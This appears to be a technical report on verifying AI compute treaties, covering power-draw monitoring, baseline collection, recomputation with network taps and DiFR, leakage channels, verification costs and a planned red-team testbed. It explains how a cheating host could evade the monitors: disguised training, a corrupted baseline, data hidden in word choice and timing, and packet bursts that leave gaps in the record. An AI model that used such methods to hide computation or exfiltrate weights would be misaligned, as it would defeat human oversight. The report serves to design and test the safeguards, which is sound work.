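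The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the detection program caught 87% of 200 simulated runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. However, 25 of the 200 runs would have escaped however long the monitoring lasted, because their repeating pattern was too well hidden for evidence to build up. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result, which a state might accept for a decisive lead. The program can also mistake innocent work with a repeating pattern, including some large batches of inference, for training.

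The simulation is weaker evidence than the coil experiments because Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data centre and wrote the model of inference power themselves. If real inference has a stronger periodic pattern than their model assumes, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%.

An agreement might limit the amount of computing instead of forbidding training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden work a verifier could rule out with a power meter. They measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 and found that it varied by a factor of about 25, mainly with the precision of the numbers. A host could therefore do its declared work with less energy per operation and use the energy saved for hidden work. In the worst case, a verifier with only a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of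 the chip's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.) That is an upper bound, but a schedule the researchers constructed hid 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also re-run the declared work and the tightest of the other restrictions they considered was in place.

### Collecting the baseline

The one-class model needs no examples of cheating, but it relies entirely on the *baseline*, the recordings of permitted work that inspectors make on the host's own chips. These recordings do two jobs. Some teach the model what permitted work looks like, and others set the alarm threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when either part is wrong:

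| Work used to teach the model | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill and idle | Decode and idle | All 188 episodes caught | 1 alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of 188 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode and idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

With decode alone in both parts, the monitor flagged idling as a violation. In this failure, which Kimpson calls loud, an idle chip would set off the alarm almost constantly, so the inspectors would soon notice that something was wrong.

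Adding idle recordings only to the set used to choose the threshold made detection much worse. The model had not been trained on idling, so it gave those windows very high scores, which raised the threshold. Hidden training then scored below the threshold, and the monitor missed every episode. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so its output was the same as it would be for an honest host. Inspectors could cause this failure without anyone cheating, by leaving one kind of work out of one set of recordings.

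A dishonest host could cause the same failure by training while the inspectors record. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold. The monitor then missed all the hidden training in the hardest of the recordings where training ran alongside inference. Since the threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed, training in about 5% of them is enough to raise it. Corrupting the recordings used to fit the monitor's model took a slightly larger share. When 7% of those windows contained training, the monitor missed an ordinary training run completely.

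Inspectors can check for a silent failure by running training themselves and seeing whether the alarm goes off. This test would expose the monitor in the last row of the table, which flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. It would not expose the 90-second corruption if the test training were undisguised, because the corrupted monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing disguised training. The test training therefore has to resemble permitted work as closely as a cheater's training would.

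An honest baseline can also be too narrow. Small baselines that Kimpson built from about four minutes of decode on a single day flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of those from the rest of the same run. Inspectors would need to record over several days, which would give the host more opportunities to interfere.

Inspectors could guard against this by witnessing the recording, but Scher and Thiergart warn that they may struggle to be sure the code they see is the code that is really running. Re-running the declared work would help, though perhaps not enough. Power measurements and re-running together could not rule out 5.9% of capacity on the A100, slightly more than the 5% share of training that made the monitor ineffective on the H200. The two experiments measured different things on different chips, so the comparison is only suggestive.

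A trial of this method therefore has to include collecting the baseline, with a host that sometimes tries to corrupt it. Suppose the host tries in 20 runs and the inspectors notice in 14 of them. In the other six, they accept a corrupted baseline, and the monitor misses all the training that follows. The detection probability against this host is 70%, even if the monitor catches 99% of hidden training with a clean baseline. If the organisers recorded the baseline themselves before the trial began, they would report 99%.

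The trial should also measure how often the inspectors have to record a new baseline. Kimpson used one small model, but a commercial host may serve dozens and replace them frequently. Any new workload unlike those in the baseline could set off the alarm until the inspectors have recorded it. If the host introduces a new model every week, the inspectors may have to return every week, and each time the host gets another chance to corrupt the baseline.

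## Leakage in the recomputation pilot

Kimpson's current sensor needs a new baseline whenever the host's permitted work changes. Recomputation avoids this by having a machine rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the output with the record. But that machine needs the customers' prompts, the replies and the model's weights, the things a host most wants to keep from a rival. A trial of recomputation therefore has to measure leakage as carefully as detection.

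Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot in one line, as network taps and a test called DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo appears to have published no results from the pilot by early December 2026, so the available figures come from research on the components and from calculation. The most detailed related design is in the working paper by Cankaya at MIRI, and the pilot may differ from it.

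### From the cable to the verdict

Cankaya's design works as follows:

1. A network tap copies all the data entering or leaving a group of servers and computes a *hash* of each batch. A hash is a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from it or find other data that matches it.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter in the cable gives the host an identical copy of the signal, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
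3. The host keeps the data itself and writes a manifest stating what each stretch of it was, such as a reply to a customer.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice down a one-way link to an isolated set of machines on the host's site.
5. The host gives these machines the matching data, the model and its settings. They check the data against the hashes, run the work again, and check whether it complied with the rules.
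6. If the machines agree, a verdict in a fixed format goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The isolated set has at least three machines: one that the host trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. The verifier can also rerun the computation on fast chips it does not trust, provided that the chips do not receive the recorded output. Without that output, they can produce a match only by doing the computation.

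A check can go wrong in three ways. If the host cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output, the record may be false or something may have malfunctioned. If the machines' results differ, no verdict is released and both sides investigate.

### Correctness and completeness

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* divides the verifier's task into checking correctness and checking completeness. A record is correct if the declared work produced the recorded output, and complete if it includes all the work.

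Random reruns test whether the records are correct. By Cankaya's figures, 3,000 reruns without a mismatch show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the records are false. But a server on an untapped cable produces no records, so no number of reruns will expose it.

A tap can also miss data on a cable it is monitoring. Amodo Design tested hashing on a 400-gigabit link using a server with 32 processor cores. Two families of hash function kept up with the link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but none of the functions tested kept up at 512 bytes or below. A link full of the smallest packets carries about 595 million of them a second. A host could deliberately create gaps in the record by sending bursts of tiny packets, so a red team should try this.

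Another weakness of the fast functions is that neither family is designed to stop someone who knows the secret key from finding other data with the same fingerprint. In Cankaya's design the host recomputes every hash, so it would need the key. BLAKE3, the only function tested that needs no key, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes. Amodo expects some verification plans to need purpose-built chips.

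A trial should seed false records and unrecorded jobs separately. Suppose reruns expose 19 of 20 false records, but the taps and other instruments reveal only 8 of 20 unrecorded jobs. From the combined score of 27 out of 40, the parties could not tell that nearly all the weakness is in checking whether the records are complete.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 as it is added. Adding the small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests it is processing together.

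These tiny differences can change a model's reply. A language model gives a score to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. In a common method of sampling, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. The noise comes from a starting number called a *seed*, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even with the random noise switched off.

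If one token changes, the rest of a regenerated reply may be completely different. DiFR therefore feeds the recorded reply back through the model and computes which token the verifier would have picked at each position. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. Where they differ, DiFR measures how far the recorded token's score falls below the score of the verifier's token. Rounding usually produces small gaps, while a different model produces larger or more frequent ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

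Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on hosts that secretly used a compressed version of the declared model, which could free chips for other work. With false alarms limited to 1%, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. Detecting a subtler change, compression of the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

DiFR works less well when the host and the verifier use different chips. For one of the three models tested, the range of honest results from A100 and H200 chips was wide enough to hide the smallest changes. If Amodo's pilot also reruns the work on H200s, it will test the easier case, and its error rates may not apply to a verifier with other hardware.

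The verifier also has to decide how many mismatches to tolerate over months of monitoring. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that honest reruns of four models mismatched on 0.4–1.75% of tokens. Between 41% and 87% of complete replies contained at least one mismatch, so raising an alarm for every mismatch would be useless.

Their monitor instead keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises after replies with mismatches that are hard to explain by rounding, and can fall after replies without them. If the host is honest, the chance that the score ever reaches the alarm level of 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 0.5% for unrepresentative calibration runs brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, however long monitoring continues. With daily checks, by contrast, the chance of a false alarm builds up over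 time. The 1% limit holds only while the mix of prompts, the model and the software stay the same as in calibration.

Exact reruns would remove the need for tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical results from repeated runs when the hardware, model weights, software versions, division of work among chips and batch size were the same. The only exceptions were some compressed models, whose software left the order of addition to be set on the chip during the run. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from part of a small model.

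DiFR and Cankaya's exact reruns cover only inference. Training often uses operations whose order varies from run to run, although repeatable alternatives exist. For now, recomputation is therefore better suited to supporting a claim that a cluster ran only inference than a claim about how a training run proceeded.

### Counting leakage in bits

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A signal with *N* distinguishable forms can carry up to log₂ *N* bits, so a choice among eight colours can carry up to three. *Channel capacity* is the most information a route can carry reliably in a given time, however the sender encodes it.

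Scoring leakage by listed facts, as in the 1967 test, shows what one team of analysts learned. Capacity sets an upper limit on what any analyst, present or future, could learn, provided the calculation includes every route by which information could leak. Capacity must be calculated separately for the verifier learning the host's secrets and for the host smuggling data past the verifier.

### What the verifier could learn

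The verifier's machine in the isolated set handles the host's weights and customer data. If the verifier built it to spy, it would still need a way to send a message out, for example by giving a wrong answer. The machines would then disagree, no verdict would leave the set, and the verifier outside would notice that it was missing. Cankaya counts this as one bit per event and proposes an agreed budget of faults, beyond which the host would become suspicious.

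By this count, a budget of *f* faults a month limits the channel to *f* bits a month. The weights of a one-terabyte model contain 8 trillion bits, so stealing them at ten bits a month would take about 67 billion years.

The cap is correct if there are only *f* occasions on which a fault could occur. With more checks than that, the spy can also choose which ones fail, and the choice carries information. If *n* results are due in a month and up to *f* may fail, the number of possible patterns is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(*n*, *k*) for *k* from 0 to *f*. The ceiling is the base-2 logarithm of that sum:

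| Faults allowed a month | Simple count | Ceiling with 30 results | Ceiling with 1,000 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 5 bits | 10 bits |
| 2 | 2 bits | 9 bits | 19 bits |
| 10 | 10 bits | 26 bits | 78 bits |

Even at 78 bits a month, stealing the weights would take more than 8 billion years. But stealing a 128-bit encryption key at that rate would take only two months, and a single bit could reveal whether the host's newest model had passed a particular test. Cankaya warns that leaks of fewer than ten bits could matter here.

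Combining the month's 1,000 checks into 30 daily results would cut the ceiling for ten faults from 78 bits to 26, but would delay the finding. Lowering the fault budget would also help, but honest machines fail too. If they cause five faults a month on average, at random, they will exceed a budget of ten about once in six years and a budget of five in more than a third of months. The trial therefore has to measure the honest fault rate before anyone can set the budget, and more reliable equipment reduces the possible leakage.

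The timing of a verdict could reveal far more than faults. If the verifier's machine can release each result at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, its timing can carry up to 10 bits, so 1,000 results can carry up to 10,000. In Cankaya's design, a device under the host's control receives the results and sends them on in batches or at random times. It also converts the light signal to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light. The verifier's machine watches a copy of the outgoing signal to check that the host has not altered the verdict.

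The checking software could also leak the weights one bit per verdict, by returning "yes" whenever a chosen bit is 1. For this reason, the design lets the machines accept only code that both sides have signed. Hashes also reveal a little, because a verifier who already has a copy of a public file can hash it in the same way and learn whether the host has loaded it.

### What the host could hide in permitted outputs

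A host that has trained a forbidden model may want to get it out of the monitored site. Taps at the site's boundary are meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, though they do not directly prevent the work itself, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. But the host has to be able to send replies to its customers, and it can hide data in the choice of words.

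In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculated how much data a compromised server could hide this way when a verifier reruns its replies. At most positions in a reply, the verifier would accept only one token, so the server can send nothing. Where the verifier would accept two, the server can send one bit by choosing between them. For one model, the total came to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token, or roughly 0.1 bits per token. They give the false-alarm rate as below 10⁻² in their summary but as 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower, in the body of the paper, so a trial would need to measure it again.

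A limit on leakage per token can still allow a large total leak if a cluster produces enough tokens. Cankaya and colleagues consider 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. At 0.1 hidden bits per token, the cluster could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in just over two days. A rack of 32 chips with the same output per chip would need about 40 years.

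| Route | Estimated ceiling | Time to send a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words, whole cluster | 40 million bits a second | 2.3 days |
| Number of packets sent every 10 milliseconds, one link | 1,900 bits a second | 130 years |
| Radio, power lines and other physical routes, if held to 1,000 bits a second | 1,000 bits a second | 250 years |
| Faked breakdowns, whole cluster | 1,250 bits a day | 18 million years |

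The figure for breakdowns assumes that the host fakes as many as would normally occur, about 96 a day. Each fake breakdown could cut off a reply at any of 8,000 positions, which gives 13 bits. The packet figure excludes the order in which packets from different connections leave, which could carry much more. To close this route, Cankaya and colleagues would have a device at the boundary fix the number and order of packets and overwrite unused or freely chosen packet header fields. Where those fields need random values, both sides would contribute to them so that neither could use them to send a message.

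The limit for physical routes is 1,000 bits a second because Cankaya judges that keeping leakage below a few thousand bits a second is much more achievable than eliminating it. The limit would prevent the theft of a large model, but a hidden research programme might need to leak only three bits, enough to identify which of eight methods worked.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested their monitor against servers that hid data in their replies. When the server did not know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. A server that knew the seed could change only near-ties, where honest mismatches are also common. On one model, the monitor still caught every stream at 0.026 hidden bits per token. On another, it caught none at 0.030 within 250 replies, enough to leak roughly 2,000 bits. A host would normally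 know the seed, so the test with a known seed is more relevant to a treaty. The monitor raised no false alarms, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues resampled the 1,000 streams from a much smaller set of replies, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials.

Exact reruns could prevent the host from sending hidden data through word choice, because only one token would be acceptable at each position. They would also require a seed that the host cannot choose. Otherwise, the host could try about a thousand seeds until one produced a genuine reply containing the ten bits it wanted to send.

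### Planting a secret

A red team can test these ceilings by trying to extract a secret the organisers have planted. Cankaya calls for red-teaming but does not describe such a test. The closest published experiment is probably by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, who designed both the hiding methods and the monitor.

To test what the verifier could learn, the organisers would store a random 1,000-bit secret with the model's weights. Part of the red team would control the verifier's machine in the isolated set, and the rest would be outside and see only the hashes and verdicts. To test what the host could hide, the red team would control the servers, and its outside members would receive replies as ordinary customers. The secret has to be longer than the expected leak, so the second test might need millions of bits. Each run needs a new secret. Some runs should have no red team, to measure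 how often the equipment sets off an alarm when nobody has tampered with it.

The share of bits the team gets right is a poor measure of the leak. Suppose it gets 600 of 1,000 right. If it learned 200 for certain and guessed the other 800, getting half right, then 200 bits leaked. If it instead had a faint signal that made each guess 60% reliable, then only about 29 bits leaked.

The organisers can distinguish these cases by asking the team how likely each bit is to be a 1. If the team gave probability *p* to the correct value, that bit scores 1 + log₂ *p*. A certain and correct answer scores 1, an even guess scores 0, and a confident mistake loses points. The total estimates how many bits leaked. The organisers should also report the time taken and whether the other side noticed, because a route that extracts 500 bits but sets off an alarm after the first 20 is less useful than one that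 extracts 50 unnoticed.

The red team should be free to use timing, faults, power lines, radio and heat as well as the official outputs. As with listed facts, a low score sets only a minimum for how much can leak, but a high score is more conclusive. If the team reliably extracts 200 bits in a month from a system with a calculated ceiling of 78, the calculation missed a route.

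## Cost and disruption of fitting one data centre for verification

Amodo's pilot uses a single rack, so a day's stoppage costs the owner very little. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, a day's stoppage would lose 2.4 million GPU-hours. Nobody appears to have published the cost of fitting a large data centre for verification, but estimates exist for most of the parts and laboratory measurements for a few. For one hypothetical site, these figures suggest that the equipment would cost a little under 1% of the site's price, and that lost computing time would soon cost more than the equipment.

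The site's 100,000 GPUs are in 390 units of 256. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) uses a price of $9.3 billion for a data centre of 200,000 GPUs, including the building, power and cooling. At that rate, this site costs $4.65 billion, or $46,500 per GPU. Spread over three years, each GPU costs $1.77 an hour, or roughly $2 with electricity and upkeep. An hour of the whole site's time is therefore worth about $200,000, and a year about $1.75 billion.

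A host could reasonably claim much more. Cankaya values a stoppage by lost sales. A 256-GPU unit that sells 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million earns $100,000 a day, or about $16 per GPU-hour. At the speed given elsewhere in the same research note, 385,000 tokens a second, the unit would produce only 33 billion tokens a day and earn about $11 per GPU-hour. Lost sales are a suitable measure for a site that sells everything it can produce, but a stoppage costs almost nothing if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

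### Buying and installing the equipment

Network taps on the outside links are cheap because text takes up little bandwidth. Cankaya estimates that a unit's replies to customers, with their formatting, use less than one gigabit a second, and multiplies this by 100 to allow for all other traffic. The taps for 200,000 GPUs would then need about 300 optical transceivers and 150 FPGAs (chips that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task). These would cost $885,000, or just under 0.01% of the data centre's upfront cost.

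That price covers only materials, and the traffic figure is calculated from one company's published serving speeds. Neither weakness matters much, since a tenfold error would still leave the taps at 0.1%. Designing the taps adds a further cost, but many sites could share it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months.

Amodo Design has not yet tested FPGAs for hashing. It instead used a server that would take up two rack slots, and each 400-gigabit link needs roughly one such server. Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card is more compact, but it reached only about 162 gigabits a second when using its built-in encryption hardware, because each packet had to cross the card's memory twice. With Cankaya's hundredfold allowance, the imaginary site has 75 full outside links. Seventy-five servers would fill about four racks and, at an assumed $15,000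 each, cost $1.1 million, or 0.02% of the site's price.

Storing the hashes could cost more than making them. A full 400-gigabit link carries about 32 million packets of 1,500 bytes a second. Hashing each packet separately, at 16 bytes per hash, would produce 45 terabytes of hashes a day. At an assumed $15 per terabyte, storing a year's hashes from 75 full links would cost about $18 million. Making one hash for each group of 100 packets would reduce this to less than $200,000, so the parties should agree on the group size before they buy anything.

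Internal links are harder to tap and cost more:

| Work | Cankaya's estimate, as a share of the site | Cost at this site | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping outside links | under 0.01% | under $0.5 million | 100 times the expected traffic |
| Tapping links to storage | 0.3–0.5% | $14–23 million | Traffic patterns published by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer |
| Sampling links between units | about 0.2% | $9 million | Hashing 0.01% of the traffic |
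| Replacing unsuitable optical links | about 1%, or 0.1% if the buyer specifies suitable ones when ordering | $47 million, or $5 million | Retail prices of transceivers |

An appendix to the research note puts the storage taps at 0.6–0.75%, but the parts it lists add up to the lower range.

Links between units carry far too much data to hash in full. One unit has 256 such links, and hashing all their traffic with Amodo's servers would take about one server per GPU. Cankaya would instead put a glass splitter on every fibre and have an optical switch connect one at random to a hashing device. The splitter takes some of the light, and many short-range fibre links have too little to spare, so the host may have to replace them. Even on the better links, a small loss of light would probably cause more failures.

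Optical taps work by splitting light, so they cannot be used on the copper links inside racks. Cankaya expects that tapping copper links would require the chip makers' cooperation and at least a year before manufacturing could begin. The prices in the table therefore exclude taps on these links, a potentially important omission. Google's largest groups of linked chips contain more than 9,000 processors, and a whole frontier training run could take place inside one group without crossing a tap between groups.

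No published study appears to have measured installation downtime. If each unit is offline for one day, the host loses $4.8 million of computing time however it schedules the work. Fitting five units at a time would take 78 days and keep about 1.3% of the site offline. Fitting every unit at once would take one day, but it would need far more fitters and cut off every customer.

### Slower computing and spare chips

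Recomputation needs few spare chips, because a small sample is enough even at a large site. Cankaya calculates that three server processors could re-run 3,200 sequences (prompts with their replies) in a day, but that reproducing a GPU's rounding as well would take at least 30. For ten times as many sequences, and longer ones, the estimate rises to 275 processors, or 2,750 with the rounding.

If 0.1% of records are false and the host falsifies sequences independently, 3,200 reruns have a 96% chance of exposing at least one false record. But the sample consists of 50 batches of 64 sequences that the GPUs processed together. If the host falsifies whole batches, the verifier has made only 50 independent checks and has a 5% chance of detection. Checking 3,200 batches would restore the 96% chance but take 64 times as much computation, which is still a tiny amount for a site of this size.

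The minimum amount of equipment therefore matters more than the sample. Cankaya's working paper for MIRI suggests that the isolated machines could fit in three racks. At 32 GPUs per rack and this site's average price per GPU, they would cost about $4.5 million.

Making the work repeatable can be much more expensive. One method makes a reply come out the same whatever else the chip is processing, and an early version reduced throughput by about 20%. At this site, that would cost $350 million a year. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from its own version. Cankaya instead proposes logging how many requests the chip processed together, which costs almost nothing.

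Taps could also slow the site by causing link failures. Suppose they cause one extra failure a day, and each sets a training job on 10,000 GPUs back by 21 minutes. The host would lose 3,500 GPU-hours per failure, which adds up to $2.6 million a year. The lost time is only 0.15% of the site's capacity, but all of it falls on one customer's job.

Security staff are a recurring expense. Cankaya's working paper calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about 4.9 full-time people. Ten posts would therefore need about 49 people, at a cost of $5.9 million a year assuming $120,000 per person.

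### Stopping the machines to wipe them

A memory wipe shows the verifier that no hidden model remains on the machines. The host fills the memory with data calculated from a number the verifier supplies, and the verifier asks for the contents of random locations. The time limit is too short for the host to recalculate the data, so it can answer correctly only if it has stored the data, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

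Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates, from tests on H200 hardware, that filling the memory of a tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Disks are far slower to fill. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Filling the drives in parallel might be faster, but Amodo Design has not yet tested this.

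The 43 minutes excludes the verifier's questions and the restart afterwards, so two hours is a safer allowance, or 26 hours with disks:

| Time between wipes | Computing time lost, memory only | Computing time lost, with disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.3% | not possible |
| 7 days | 1.2% | 15% |
| 30 days | 0.3% | 3.6% |

Amodo doesn't say how often wipes are needed, but the frequency can be estimated from the size of the violation. A training run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. If it were hidden on 1% of this site's chips, it would last nearly 12 days, so a weekly wipe would destroy it before it finished. On 10% of the chips it would last 28 hours, so only daily wipes would be sure to interrupt it. Weekly wipes are therefore enough only if other instruments reliably catch a run on that many chips.

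Wiping memory alone achieves little if the host can save the hidden model on a local disk. To prevent this, the host would have to move the disks out of the servers and behind tapped storage links. Amodo plans to study this arrangement.

The host also has to wipe all machines joined by untapped links at the same time, or it could move the hidden data from one to another. If the units can communicate only through taps, the host can wipe them in turn. About five of the 390 units would then be offline at any moment, and customers might notice only a slight drop in capacity. If the units share untapped links, as they might for training, the whole site has to stop for two hours every week. In both cases, the site loses an average of 1.2% of its computing time.

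### Paying for proof instead

A cryptographic proof could replace some of the guarded equipment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. The proof is *zero-knowledge*, meaning it does not reveal the model's weights. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development.

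Producing a proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing the answer, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The comparison used Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token.

If a host proves a share *s* of its replies, and the replies are of similar length, the extra computing is 72*s* to 94*s* times the cost of serving them all:

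| Share of replies proved | Extra computing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7,200–9,400% |
| 1% | 72–94% |
| 0.1% | 7.2–9.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.7–0.9% |

Even 0.1% would be a heavy burden for a busy site, which would need up to 9,400 more GPUs to serve as many customers.

However, a verifier can check a fixed number of replies instead of a fixed percentage. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so proving a 1,024-token request takes 9.3 seconds and proving a sample of 3,200 takes 8.3 hours. One spare GPU could therefore produce the day's proofs, however many replies the site sent. Checking each proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, which would add another 15 hours for the whole sample. Longer texts and larger models would need more GPUs, but probably dozens rather than thousands. As with recomputation, the host has to hash all its replies before the verifier picks the sample.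 Otherwise, it could run the declared model only for the replies it has to prove.

Re-running a reply on three machines takes three times the computing of the original answer, far less than a proof needs. The sample is so small that the difference hardly matters, and a proof could save the cost of guarding a room where the verifier's machines handle the host's secrets. But FlashProve doesn't show what else the site's chips were doing, so the host would still need taps and wipes. The software also needs careful auditing, since Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that its paper, formal proofs and running code match.

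Proof of training is further off. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. They estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, whereas an earlier estimate was about 500,000 times the cost of training. Most of the overhead comes from making training exactly repeatable, which slowed training of a small model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs, and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models like Maverick that use only some of their parameters for each token. If the whole imaginary site were used for training, a 2–10% slowdown would cost $35–175 million a year.

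### A challenge inspection

Suppose an alarm leads to one challenge inspection a year, lasting 84 hours, the limit for such inspections in the chemical weapons treaty. The inspectors freeze the whole site for four hours to secure the evidence, then keep five units offline for the remaining 80 hours. The lost computing time costs about $1 million. The inspection also takes 1,000 hours of work by inspectors and host staff, which adds $150,000 at an assumed $150 an hour.

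If the inspectors froze the whole site for all 84 hours, the loss would be $16.8 million. Spread over a year, this is about the same as a constant 1% slowdown. But a host can plan for a constant slowdown by buying 1% more chips, whereas a sudden stoppage of three and a half days could also break contracts with customers.

### The budget for one site

The budget covers verifying a claim that the data centre runs only inference. It assumes that the site's fibre links are suitable for taps, that the servers have no local disks, and that the host wipes memory weekly. It includes twice the estimated materials for the outside taps, to provide spares.

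| One-off cost | $ million |
|---|---|
| Taps on outside links | 0.9 |
| Taps on storage links, at 0.4% | 18.6 |
| Sampling of links between units, at 0.2% | 9.3 |
| Isolated machines for recomputation | 4.5 |
| One day offline for each unit | 4.8 |
| Fitting and testing (60 people for three months) | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **41.1** |

| Yearly cost | $ million |
|---|---|
| Weekly memory wipes | 20.8 |
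| Average slowdown of 0.5% from logging and link failures | 8.8 |
| Guards and escorts | 5.9 |
| Equipment upkeep, at 10% of purchase price | 3.3 |
| Host staff (15 people) | 3.0 |
| Resident inspectors (10 people) | 2.0 |
| One challenge inspection | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **45.0** |

The staffing, upkeep and slowdown figures are assumptions. The one-off cost is 0.9% of the site's price. In the working paper, Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. This site meets the 1% target when the equipment starts working, but yearly costs exceed the one-off cost within the first year. Over three years, the total is $176 million, or 3.8% of the site's price.

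Lost computing time makes up about two-thirds of the yearly cost, with wipes the largest item. At $16 per GPU-hour instead of $2, the lost time would cost about $250 million a year. Wiping local disks every week would raise the cost of wipes alone from $21 million to $271 million. Doubling the number of guards would add only $6 million. A trial should therefore put more effort into measuring stoppages and slowdowns than into pricing taps exactly.

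### A log that another site can use

A total in dollars is of little use to another site, which will have different chips, wages and networks. The log should record quantities separately from prices and group them by what makes each cost grow:

| Cost grows with | What to record |
|---|---|
| Number of sites | Guard posts, hours covered, isolated machines, work on design and approval |
| Number of units | Fitters' hours, time offline, hashing devices |
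| Number of links | Copper or type of fibre, speed, packet sizes, light lost, failures before and after installation |
| Memory and disks per server | Capacity, and the time taken to fill, question and restart the machines |
| Number of models and software versions | Setup time for reruns or proofs, and speed on the same work with monitoring on and off |
| Number of inspections | Staff hours, chips stopped, and the length of each stoppage |

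The log should list every stoppage separately, because 100 stoppages of six minutes and one of ten hours have the same total.

Suppose a trial on four units costs $6 million for the isolated machines and guards, plus $100,000 for each unit, or $6.4 million in total. At the average of $1.6 million per unit, a site with 390 units would cost an estimated $624 million. If the trial records the two kinds of cost separately, and the same isolated machines and guards are enough for the larger site, the estimate is $45 million.

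## The red-team test of a sixteen-GPU cluster

Monitoring equipment is useful only if a host that wants to cheat cannot easily defeat it. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, describes a planned 18-month project to test the company's equipment at a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. Lucid will fit its equipment to two of the institute's servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and a red team under the institute's authority will try to defeat it while the servers do their ordinary work.

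Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after July 2026, describes the testbed as already operating, while Lucid's undated post refers to starting it. Lucid appears to have published no results by early December 2026, so for now outsiders can judge only the test's design.

Lucid has an interest in the outcome. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), the company raised $13 million in November, sells verification alongside its own rented computing, and will spend part of the money on a dedicated verification cluster. According to MATS's *Lucid Computing*, its chief executive, Kristian Rönn, once worked on global catastrophic risks at the University of Oxford. Money is therefore probably not the only motive, but believing in the cause may make a founder just as reluctant to report a failure as needing a sale would.

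### Three claims and the evidence for them

The equipment is meant to check where the computing runs, how the host uses it and which model is loaded. It works as follows:

1. A separate chip starts up before the rest of the server. It checks the basic software of each component, gives the server a fixed identity and signs readings of its power use.
2. Protected areas inside the processors produce signed reports, called *attestations*, of which software and which model are loaded.
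3. A programmable network card and a second device limit the traffic and record measurements of it, but not its contents.
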